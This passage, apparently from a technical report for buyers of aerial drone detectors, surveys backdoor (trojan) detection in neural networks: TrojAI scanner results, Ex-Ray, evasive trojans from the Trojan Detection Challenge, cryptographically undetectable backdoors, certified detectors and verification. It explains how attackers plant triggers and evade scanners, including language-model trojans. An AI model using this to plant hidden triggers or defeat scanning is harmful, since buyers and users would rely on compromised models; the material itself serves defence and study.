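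A small patch that works on nearly every image is more likely to be a planted trigger than a natural one. This rule is harder to apply to a scanner's output, because ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often work on only 50% to 70% of images. A reconstructed patch with a success rate in that range could be either a rough copy of a planted trigger or a natural trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude from the patch experiment that natural vulnerabilities did not distort TrojAI's scores, but they also write in the same report that such weaknesses often led to false alarms. The experiment covers one round of sign classifiers, so it can't rule out distortion in other rounds.

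### A test on satellite images

A natural trigger doesn't have to be a patch. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that labels buildings and sites in aerial images. Most schools in its training data have a football pitch nearby and most military bases don't, so the network learns to associate pitches with schools. An army could then disguise a base by building a football pitch on it.

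To look for such weaknesses, the testers trained a vision transformer on Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite images in about 60 categories. It classified 67% of images correctly. They then tested whether its errors depended on circumstances that have nothing to do with the category, such as the hour, the month, the cloud cover or the longitude. For images of one category, they calculated

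S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here *p* is the error rate on the *n* images inside a window, such as the hour from 8 to 9, *p′* is the error rate on the *n′* images outside it, and *p** is the error rate on all of them. If the window made no difference, *S* would rarely fall outside the range −2 to 2.

For military facilities, *S* was −14.3 for the hour from 8 to 9, and −15.5 for longitudes from 30 to 60 degrees east, which include much of the Middle East. A negative value means fewer errors inside the window, so the network recognised military facilities less reliably at other hours and in other parts of the world.

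These values mean that the differences are unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure how large the differences are. With 10,000 images in each group, even error rates of 30% and 35% would give a value of about −7.5. The method also assumes that the circumstances are independent, although satellites often pass over a region at about the same local time. The testers did not establish whether models with high values also cause more false alarms. A drone buyer could still use the calculation to find out whether a detector misses more trucks at dusk or on sand, and it needs only test images with their time and place.

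### How Ex-Ray sorts triggers

Ex-Ray, a method from Liu and colleagues, tries to decide whether a trigger found by another scanner is natural or planted. It assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes, like the red cross on an ambulance, while a planted trigger can consist of something unrelated.

The program looks at the features that the network has calculated at one of its later layers. Let *g* be the part of the network up to that layer and *h* the rest. The program searches for the smallest mask *M*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, that satisfies both of these conditions:

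h((1 − M) · g(van) + M · g(ambulance)) = ambulance

h(M · g(van) + (1 − M) · g(ambulance)) = van

Exchanging the features in the mask makes the model classify a van as an ambulance and an ambulance as a van. The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can also succeed by suppressing the features of a van, and a search in one direction can miss those features.

The program calculates one mask, M₁, from ordinary pictures of vans and ambulances. It calculates another, M₂, from pictures of vans with and without the suspicious patch. Then it measures how far the two overlap:

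overlap = sum(min(M₁, M₂)) / min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

Suppose there are five features and M₁ is (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). If the patch is a red cross, M₂ might be (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0, 0). The smaller values for each feature add up to 1.6, and the smaller mask total is also 1.6, so the overlap is 1.6/1.6, or 100%, and the trigger looks natural. If the patch is a chessboard, M₂ might be (0, 0.2, 0, 1, 0.8). The overlap is then 0.2/2.0, or 10%, and the trigger looks planted. Because the search for a mask is partly random, Ex-Ray also treats a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other on at least 80% of the images.

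Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS, an older trigger-inversion scanner, and tested the combination on the Round 2 training models. For polygon triggers, false alarms fell from 218 to 19 of the 552 clean models, but trojans caught also fell, from 254 to 198 of 276.

If one model in 1,000 is trojaned, then by these figures the chance that an alarm is correct rises from 0.2% to 2%, but the chance that a passed model has a trojan also rises, from about 1 in 7,600 to 1 in 3,400. On TrojAI's test server, Ex-Ray raised the ROC-AUC of ABS from 0.736 to 0.892 in Round 2 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in Round 4.

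Two of Ex-Ray's mistakes show the limits of judging a trigger by whether it resembles the classes involved. In one clean model, two traffic signs looked so alike that an arbitrary smudge was enough to change the model's classification from one to the other. The smudge resembled neither sign, so Ex-Ray classified it as a planted trigger. In a trojaned model, the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural. An attacker could cause the second mistake deliberately by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class, such as a faded red cross that makes a model classify army vans as ambulances.

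### Whether a buyer should care about the difference

Liu and colleagues think the distinction between natural and planted triggers matters. Any network that has to separate two similar birds will have natural triggers between them, so a scanner that rejects every such model is of little use, and the model's developer has done nothing wrong. In their view, a buyer can use a model with natural triggers cautiously but should not use one with a planted trigger. Retraining may also work less well against natural triggers. In a small trial with five clean and five trojaned models, they retrained each model to ignore its trigger and then measured how large a patch had to be to fool it. The average size rose from 19 to 97 pixels for planted triggers but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones, and the models with natural triggers lost more accuracy.

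However, an opponent can exploit a weakness no matter how it arose, as with the red tarpaulins. Reese and colleagues found natural triggers less reliable than planted ones but still reliable enough to worry about. A filter such as Ex-Ray removes natural triggers from the list of alarms, so a buyer who looks only at the filtered result may deploy a detector that a red cross can fool.

A planted trigger is more urgent than a natural one, mainly because whoever planted it already knows it. To discover a natural trigger, an opponent needs a copy of the model, a similar model or many trials in front of the drone. A natural trigger can still cause harm, particularly if the detector derives from a public model that the opponent can also download. A buyer can use Ex-Ray to decide what to say to the supplier, but should still test from the air every trigger that Ex-Ray sets aside as natural, because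 the crew needs to know about any that work at operating height.

### Why scores don't carry over to other models

Published error rates apply to models like those tested. TrojAI's testers ran the scanners submitted to the image-classification rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. The tasks were similar, but many scanners did well only on their own round. One team's scanner did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Another group's scanners became more general over time, and some of its February submissions also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. A supplier's aerial detector differs from the models in these rounds much more than the rounds differ from each other.

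A scanner can also memorise its training models. In TrojAI's February 2021 round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, which the team couldn't see. The next version did worse on the training models and better on the other two sets. A buyer should therefore disregard any score on models that the developer had while building the scanner. Teams could also have learned the test models by submitting repeatedly, but Reese and colleagues found no sign of this, since test results were not much better than holdout results.

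How a supplier trains a model also affects the scan. According to Reese and colleagues, many scanners coped well with different architectures and source datasets. But they were extremely sensitive to factors including the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy, the noise level and the kind of trigger. The number of triggers also mattered. In one round, models with two triggers were easier to identify than models with one.

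A buyer seldom knows these settings but could write them into the contract. Anyone who tests a scanner by planting trojans in a few detectors should then use the supplier's settings and also vary them. If the scanner catches the trojan after 20 passes but misses it after 40, its catch rate depends on a setting that the supplier can change without telling anyone.

### Combining scanners

Running two scanners can reduce either false alarms or missed trojans, depending on how the buyer combines the results. Suppose each scanner catches 90% of trojans and flags 5% of clean models, and their errors are independent. If the buyer rejects a model only when both scanners flag it, they catch 81% of trojans and reject 0.25% of clean models. With one model in 1,000 trojaned, 24% of the rejected models have a trojan, compared with 1.8% when the buyer uses only one scanner. If the buyer rejects a model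 when either scanner flags it, they catch 99% of trojans but also reject nearly 10% of clean models. About 1 in 90,000 of the models that pass then has a trojan.

Different scanners' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A natural trigger can mislead several scanners in the same way, and if one gradient search misses a trigger, another may well miss it too.

In one TrojAI study, the testers trained a program to combine the best scanner from each team. The combination had a lower, and so better, cross-entropy than the best single scanner in every round from 0 to 10 except Round 2, where it scored 0.334 and the single scanner scored 0.324. For the object detectors of Round 10, it lowered cross-entropy from 0.247 to 0.210. The testers trained and checked these combinations on different parts of the same test set.

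A stricter study trained the combinations on the test models and checked them on the holdout models:

| Scanners in the combination | Cross-entropy, Round 3 (images) | Cross-entropy, Round 6 (text) |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible scanners | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| The best single team's scanners | 0.233 | 0.280 |

In Round 3, five selected scanners did practically as well as all 17 combined. Using different kinds of scanners seems to help more than using many, since scanners from the same team tended to resemble each other. The way of combining their scores also mattered. Single decision trees, which apply a short series of yes-or-no questions to the scores, could do much worse on the holdout models than on the models they had learned from. When the testers repeated the Round 6 study 1,000 times on random parts of the data, 1.2% of the combinations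 using all the scanners had a cross-entropy above 0.4, which was worse than any combination of the four selected scanners.

Reese and colleagues report that combinations of scanners improved results on the test models but varied in robustness on the holdout models. Training a combination also requires labelled clean and trojaned models similar to the purchased one. A drone buyer without them has to use a simple rule, such as examining any model that either scanner flags.

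### Trojans that work only some of the time

TrojAI accepted a trojaned model for its official sets only if the trigger worked reliably. An attacker who gets many chances may accept a less reliable trigger, because a weaker trojan needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces. The testers therefore tried the scanners on language models whose trojans had turned out too weak for the official sets.

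For models that answer questions about a text, the testers measured a trojan's strength by how well the answers matched what the attacker wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official models had to score above 0.75. The weak models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The testers ran every scanner that teams had submitted up to March 2024. Most did slightly worse than before, but the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

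The results for larger language models were much less reassuring. In that round's official models, every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. The testers also collected 12 models in which every trigger fell short of that. Four teams' scanners scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official models, but their results on the 12 models with weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing.

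The twelve models show that a perfect score can fall sharply after a modest change in the attack, but they are too few to estimate how much worse a scanner gets. Both experiments used language models, so they don't show what would happen with an aerial detector. A painted trigger that fails in bright sun is a different case, because the trojan in the weights may be as strong and as easy to find as before.

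### Attackers who know the scanner

A benchmark measures a scanner's catch rate on trojans that were made before the scanner was run on them. A real attacker can download the scanner and test his models before delivery. Suppose the scanner catches 90% of trojans of a certain kind. The attacker trains trojaned models from different random starts and scans each one. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing, he needs ten attempts on average to get one that passes. He delivers only that model, so the scanner's catch rate against him is zero.

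If one supplier in ten plants a trojan that the scanner misses, then out of 100,000 models, all 10,000 trojaned ones pass, along with 85,500 of the 90,000 clean ones. The chance that a passed model has a trojan is then 10.5%, slightly higher than the 10% before the scan, because the scanner has removed only clean models.

An attacker can also train the model to evade detection. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a track of a 2022 NeurIPS competition in which participants had to plant trojans in 200 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each trojan needed an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers then ran three scanners on the networks, including Meta Neural Trojan Detection, and recorded the highest ROC-AUC among the three.

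Detection reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on ordinary trojans and 0.74 on the organisers' own evasive trojans. To make the evasive ones, the organisers started from clean networks, penalised any change that made the weights look unusual, and trained the networks to ignore near-copies of the trigger. The three best entries lowered the ROC-AUC to between 0.49 and 0.54.

These last figures somewhat exaggerate the success. The rules rewarded participants for pushing two of the scanners below 0.5, but a buyer can make a scanner that ranks models the wrong way round useful again by reversing its scores. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, however, fell to the level of guessing, even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted trojans.

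In the final round, the organisers used one of the three best methods to make new trojaned networks and invited others to find them. Three established scanners did poorly, with Neural Cleanse scoring 0.60 and ABS and Meta Neural Trojan Detection both scoring about 0.5. But two teams scored a perfect 1.0, one of them with a classifier trained directly on the networks' weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new scanner may still detect a trojan that evades existing ones.

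The competition favoured the side that moved last, because the attackers knew which scanners they had to evade and the teams building new scanners then knew what kind of trojan to look for. The detection teams also had labelled networks to learn from, which a buyer facing an unknown attack would lack. The networks in the final round had only five layers, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the scanners would work on an object detector with 41 million weights.

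Later experiments have had mixed results. Gradient shaping evaded gradient-based scanners in TrojAI, while three attempts to evade ODSCAN failed. Liu and colleagues had earlier attacked Ex-Ray by training a network to process the trigger much as it processes the target class. The combination of ABS and Ex-Ray still flagged the trojaned network, but it also raised false alarms on up to 20% of the 20 clean networks in the trial, compared with none under the weakest attack. The trojaned network had lost at most two points of accuracy. A stronger attack raised false alarms to 65% but lowered the network's accuracy by seven points, which a buyer might notice. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI did only limited work on advanced attacks.

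This suggests how to use existing scanners, though it doesn't settle whether a trojan could escape every possible one. A buyer should keep its choice of scanners, settings and thresholds secret from suppliers, and limit how many attempts each supplier gets to pass. The buyer should also keep the exact file of every approved model. An attacker can prepare a trojan only for scanners that exist at delivery, so rescanning the file a year later with a new method may find what the first scan missed.

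## Whether the absence of a trojan can be proved

A new scanner may find a trojan that every earlier one missed, so a buyer would rather have proof that the model contains none. Suppliers and researchers use "certified" for three different claims of this sort, and regulators also give the word legal meanings.

The weakest claim is that nobody has found a trojan. To support it, a supplier needs a record of the exact file scanned, the scanners and their settings, and the scanners' error rates on similar models. The claim covers only past scans, so it stays true even if someone finds a trojan later.

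A supplier may instead claim that the model has no trojan of a stated kind. For example, it may claim that no patch of 10 by 10 pixels, in any colours and at any position, makes the model label 90% of trucks as market stalls. There are far too many such patches to try one by one, so the supplier needs a mathematical argument that covers all of them.

The broadest claim is that a network contains no trojan at all. Proving this would require evidence covering every possible trigger, including colour filters and arrangements of vehicles, and every possible effect. It would also require a definition of the correct output for every input, because a trojan can be distinguished from an ordinary mistake only by comparison with an honestly trained model. Cryptographers have shown that, under certain standard assumptions, no practical test can provide this evidence for some networks.

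### A trojan locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) begin *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* by assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but would take an impractical amount of computing to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but practically all modern encryption depends on them.

If one-way functions exist, then digital signatures do too. A signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. She can use the secret key to sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody can forge a signature in a practical amount of time without the secret key.

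The attacker adds a second calculation that runs alongside a finished classifier. This calculation treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On ordinary inputs the signature is invalid, and the model gives its usual answer. If the signature is valid, the added calculation replaces that answer with whatever the attacker wants. To trigger the trojan, the attacker signs the message part of an image and writes the signature into the other part, for instance by changing pixel values too slightly for anyone to see.

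This method works for any classifier, whatever its architecture and training. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't detect the trojan, because finding a single input on which the trojaned model and the original differ would amount to forging a digital signature. A tester with the weights can't find such an input either, so trigger inversion would also fail. But this tester may see the added calculation, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide, so comparing the file with the published design could expose it.

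The attacker can also protect the trojan from fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that further gradient-based training leaves every weight unchanged. However, a buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the training had no effect.

A painted mark could hardly set off this trojan. The signature has to match the rest of the image, which changes from frame to frame, so the attacker would need access to the video between the camera and the network. Painting a message and its signature together, like a QR code, would avoid this problem but need more pixels than a small patch provides. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which needs a grid of at least 23 by 23 pixels at one pixel per bit, while a 50 cm patch at 5 cm of ground per pixel covers only 10 by 10. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies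 the signature construction to image classification and notes that decoding the trigger adds considerable computing overhead.

### Trojans hidden from a buyer who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a trojan from testers who can see every weight, but only in networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. In one version, the network sorts inputs *x* into two classes by the sign of

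w₁ · cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + w₂ · cos(2π(g₂ · x + b₂)) + …

A program draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random from a bell curve, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest supplier draws the *gᵢ* so that, for a secret pattern *k*, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the input lands in the other class.

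To tell these numbers from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Another version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, functions that turn negative values into zero. It relies on the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random web of connections.

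An aerial object detector, by contrast, has dozens of trained layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the proof doesn't carry over to such a network. First, the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides a definite standard for an honest network, and a trained model has no such standard. Second, the proof concerns a single layer, so the trojan's signal doesn't have to pass through many others.

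Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make the more damaging criticism that, in the lattice version, someone without the secret pattern can find stronger adversarial examples than the attacker gets from it, so the trojan gives the attacker no advantage.

Later work covers more networks but has its own conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) shows how to hide trojans in networks that the supplier has obfuscated, which means scrambling their workings without changing their outputs. The trojan stays hidden even from a buyer who has the weights and architecture. However, Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical. The honest models also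 have to contain obfuscated calculations, so a buyer could refuse any model that contains them.

Two papers from May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extend the approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, which are much closer to the networks in a drone. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, one paper has a result based on a computational hardness assumption, and the other reports experiments in which its trojan survived several defences.

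Even a tester with unlimited computing time could not reliably detect the trojan designed by Bogdanov and colleagues. It works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input values into *m* numbers, and whose later layers do not magnify or shrink differences by much. The inputs must also be whole numbers from a limited range. The best possible test does better than guessing by roughly √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. If the first layer compresses a million pixel values into 100 numbers, this is about 1%.

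Unlike an ordinary trojan's trigger, which changes the output, the secret pattern leaves the output almost the same even though it changes the image a great deal. The supplier tampers only with the random matrix, so the attack could be prevented if the buyer generated the matrix instead. Standard aerial detectors have no layer that uses such a matrix.

### What the impossibility results leave open

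These results prove that certain networks can contain undetectable trojans. They don't show that attackers use them, and a trojan planted by ordinary data poisoning has no cryptographic protection. A scan is still worth running, but it can't prove that no trojan exists. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a trojan.

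A buyer who controls the training can avoid part of this problem. In principle, a supplier can prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the attack on one-layer networks changes only those. The buyer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them honestly, or several independent servers could generate them together.

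Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. It also suits only a buyer who knows how to train the model and rents just the computers, whereas a drone buyer usually pays for the supplier's expertise too. And if someone has poisoned the agreed data, training the model exactly as agreed will still produce a trojan.

Another approach is to remove a trojan without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing off germs you can't see, and adapt their method from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap round, as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has it add the two results. None of the three additions reveals *x* or *y*, so a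 wrong answer planted for that pair does no harm. Each attempt fails about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³), but the majority answer of 101 attempts is wrong only about 1% of the time.

A proof for a learned model has to rely on some regularity in the true answers instead of on arithmetic. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have proofs for cases where the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model, which may be malicious throughout. But nobody has such a formula for whether an aerial image shows a truck. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

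The 2022 paper on undetectable trojans proposes a simpler method, averaging the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This works if the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, or make the model give the wrong answer for every input near the triggered one.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender could recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their game, the attacker chooses a function from a known family and then receives a randomly chosen input to use as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the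 altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can learn a new function from examples of the received function's answers, then compare the two functions' answers on the suspect input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has less than a 20% chance of including an altered answer, so the new function probably hasn't learned the trojan. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors.

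The sample must also be much larger than the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of answers. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. A detector with 41 million weights might therefore require far more than 41 million images, and the guarantee would cover only trojans that affect far fewer than one ordinary image in 41 million.

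A defender with limited computing time can still succeed if the family of functions can be learned efficiently. Decision trees have an even quicker defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender rejects any input that takes the tree unusually many yes-or-no questions to classify, because an attacker who may change the output for only a few inputs has to hide the change deep in the tree. But for general circuits of practical size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation do. Even the favourable results don't apply directly to a drone, because they assume that the attacker can't choose the trigger, and a real attacker can.

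### Proving that no small patch works

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, aim to prove the more limited claim that a network has no trojan of a stated kind. The buyer specifies a patch size, a target label and a success rate. The program then tries to prove that no patch of that size, stamped at the same position on every image, makes the network output the target label at that rate or higher.

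For each position, the program treats the patch's pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1 and keeps the rest of the image fixed. It then calculates limits for every neuron, layer by layer. Exact calculation is slow because the ReLU function bends at zero, so the program encloses the function between straight lines. If a ReLU's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but this line allows anything up to 0.75. The limits are therefore loose, but they never exclude an output that could occur.

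At the last layer, the program compares the scores of the labels. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the score for "3" may stay above 4.1 whatever the patch shows, while the score for "0" stays below 3.5, so no patch at that position can make the network read the image as a "0". If the ranges overlap, the program collects the conditions from several images, all with the same unknown patch, and passes them to a solver, which looks for pixel values that satisfy all the conditions.

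If no position has a solution, the program has proved that no patch makes the network misclassify all of these images. If the solver finds a solution, the program checks whether the patch works, since loose limits can produce false solutions. It also runs a gradient search for a working patch. Sometimes it can neither find one nor rule one out, and the result is "unknown".

A real trojan seldom works on every image, so Pham and Sun add a statistical test. If a trigger works on at least 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set at least 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The program can therefore prove that no trigger works on all five at most 41% of the time. In one example, with the test's error rates set to 1%, Pham and Sun had enough evidence after 95 random sets that no such trigger existed for the label "0". That is the smallest number of sets that can be enough at these settings,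 so the program must have found a proof for every set.

They tried the program on 51 small networks that classify handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels, so it could appear in 676 positions. Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, but one had layers of 1,024 neurons and three were convolutional, the type common in image analysis. The program attempted one proof for each of ten target labels per network, using a fixed set of 100 images, and completed 455 of the 510 proofs.

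These 455 proofs rule out only a patch that fools every usable image in the set. A trojan that works on 95 of 100 images could still be present. Pham and Sun tested the more useful guarantee, that no patch reaches a given success rate, on only six networks, none with more than 50 neurons in a layer. In the best setting, they proved three networks safe for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Each of these four networks took between half an hour and eight hours to check.

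At a required success rate of 80%, the program found working triggers for two labels in a network that Pham and Sun had trained on clean data. These are natural trojans, so failing to prove that a network has no trojan doesn't show that anyone planted one.

A drone's network is much too large for this method as tested. In a frame of 960 by 540 pixels, a 10-by-10 patch has about 505,000 positions, nearly 750 times as many as in the digit experiment. The network with 1,024 neurons per layer took four hours for its 100 images. With that many more positions, it would take about four months, and the time can also grow with the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer. An object detector would also require proving a different property, because the program would have to track thousands of proposals through the code that filters them.

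Faster computers won't necessarily solve this. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks when the patch's pixel values are limited to a fixed list. This puts it among the hardest problems one level above checking for adversarial examples in a standard ranking of difficulty. Trojan detection is harder because it means determining whether a single patch works for *all* inputs in a given set, whereas checking for adversarial examples means determining whether some change to an input makes the network fail.

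Therefore, no program can replace the search over patches with a manageable number of ordinary robustness checks unless levels of this ranking turn out to be the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. The cryptographic results concern networks that an attacker has built to be hard to verify, and Wurm points out that neither finding implies the other.

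Even a completed proof may not hold once the network runs on the drone. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes trojans that respond to the computing environment and need no trigger in the image. One design would change the network's answer only if the top-left pixel is bright and the processor calculates with 32-bit numbers. The trojans in the experiments had very large weights and were easy to spot. A buyer should still ask whether a proof covers the arithmetic of the exact file that runs on the device.

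### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified detector is a scanner with a proof that it will flag any trojan meeting certain conditions. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) call *CBD* the first certified detector. It takes one clean image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of each image with random noise added, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. For each class, it then averages these shares over all the images, and the largest average is the model's score.

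Suppose a model has four classes. If every noisy copy stays in its own class, each class has an average share of 25%, and the score is 0.25. Now suppose a trojan targets "market stall", and noise pushes 40% of the copies of each of the other three images into that class. The average share for "market stall" is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4, or 0.55. Noise can move the copies this way because a trigger that tolerates noise surrounds each triggered image with a region labelled "market stall". If the trigger changes the image only slightly, noise around the clean image reaches into this region.

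To decide which scores are suspicious, the buyer trains up to 100 clean reference models on a small set of images and calculates their scores. The detector flags a model whose score is higher than nearly all of these. Xiang and colleagues prove that it will flag a trojan if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any test image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. σ is the strength of the noise, and *s* is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. π is the share of an image's noisy triggered copies that the network still assigns to the target class, taken for the image where this share is lowest. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

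Suppose *s* is 0.3, π is 0.99 and σ is 1.15, the value Xiang and colleagues used for traffic signs. The bracket is then 0.52 + 2.33, or 2.85, and the detector is certain to flag any trigger with Δ below 3.3. The buyer doesn't know the trigger, so he can't check whether a particular attack meets this condition, but if the model passes, he can conclude that it contains no trojan that does.

Xiang and colleagues measured how many trojans met the condition and how many the detector actually caught. The first four rows of the table are for faint random patterns with Δ of at most 0.75, and the last three are for a small square patch like the one in *BadNets*:

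| Images and trigger | Detection guaranteed | Trojans detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, faint pattern | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers, faint pattern | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, faint pattern | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet photographs, faint pattern | 40% | 72% | 10% |
| Traffic signs, square patch | 15% | 90% | 0% |
| House numbers, square patch | 65% | 95% | 0% |
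| CIFAR-10 photographs, square patch | 25% | 75% | 25% |

The detector caught most of the square patches, but the guarantee covered far fewer of them because a patch changes the pixels it covers by a large amount. These figures come from 50 trojaned models per row for the faint patterns and 20 for the patches.

Xiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds if the reference models tend to score at least as high as a well-trained clean model. This limit can be well above the nominal rate. For the results on square patches in the table, they discarded the highest 20% of the reference scores as outliers and set the nominal rate to 5%. With many reference models, the guaranteed limit is then about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%.

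The guarantee excludes models with several triggers or target classes. The detector also misses *WaNet*, an attack that distorts each image slightly and differently. Xiang and colleagues found that noise and a majority vote quickly reduced the attack's success on traffic signs and house numbers, so it may also fail on images from a real camera. *RPP* (2026) instead guarantees the detection of individual poisoned images within a stated range of trigger sizes.

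### A roof mark of unknown size

Neither kind of guarantee suits a painted mark whose size the buyer doesn't know. Formal verification requires the buyer to choose a maximum patch size. A proof for a large square also covers any smaller trigger that fits inside it, whatever its shape. But at 5 cm of ground per pixel, a square as wide as a truck roof is 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 40% of a six-metre truck. A patch that large could contain a picture of a market stall. Even a clean model would probably fail on some patch of that size, so the guarantee would be false and couldn't be proved.

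With a limit of 10 by 10 pixels, the claim is more likely to be true, but an attacker can exceed the limit by painting a mark 60 cm wide. The physical size that the limit covers also depends on altitude. If the drone descends to half its height, a 50 cm mark grows from 10 to 20 pixels across and falls outside the proof. The certificate would therefore have to state a minimum altitude for each size of mark.

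Pham and Sun also assume that the patch has the same pixel values and the same position in every image. A buyer could deal with position by cropping each image to center the truck. But sun, shade and viewing angle change the pixels of a real mark, and a proof about one fixed pattern doesn't cover these changes. To cover them, the buyer would need a formula for how they alter the mark, which the program could add to its conditions. Pham and Sun suggest this for triggers that blend into an image to a known degree.

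The certified detector has the opposite difficulty, because its guarantee weakens as a mark becomes larger or bolder. A mark of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour channels has 300 pixel values. Keeping Δ below 3.3, as in the example above, limits the average change to about 48 of the 255 brightness levels. At half the altitude, the same mark has 1,200 values, and the limit falls to 24 levels. White paint on a dark roof might change each value by 150 levels or more, which is far outside the guarantee at either height. An attacker who wants a mark to survive haze and video compression has good reason to use strong contrast, so the guarantee is least likely to cover the marks that work best from the air.

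## From one approved model to a fleet of devices

A buyer who has scanned one detector may install it on 500 drones. Some drones may have a different chip that needs the weights in another format. Some may retrain their copies on local images, and every drone will eventually get an update. The original scan covers only some of these copies.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines three senses in which a classifier and its converted version can be the same. The strictest requires identical scores for every class on every possible image. A looser one requires only the same final label on every possible image, and the loosest requires the same label on a sample of tested images. A tester can confirm only the loosest, and a trojan doesn't affect the result if no image in the sample carries the trigger.

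| Copy on the device | Does the original scan apply? |
|---|---|
| Identical file, same software and chip | Yes, though any trojan it missed is now on every device |
| Same weights, compressed or compiled for another chip | Only to the file before conversion |
| Copy adapted to local images | No |
| Updated copy | No, because the weights are new |

Identical model files can behave differently if the software around them differs. A trojan that lowers the confidence score for a truck to 0.4 hides the truck on a drone with a detection threshold of 0.5, but not on one with a threshold of 0.3. A drone that shrinks each frame before analysis may lose a small painted trigger that another drone records clearly. The approval should therefore list these settings along with the file.

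### Storing weights in fewer bits

Training programs usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation means storing it in fewer bits, often eight, which allow 256 different values. At eight bits, a detector with 41 million weights takes up 41 megabytes instead of 164, and a small chip can run it faster.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, give the usual formula for *b* bits. A program first calculates a step size from the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and then rounds every weight *w* to the nearest step:

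s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = s · round(w / s)

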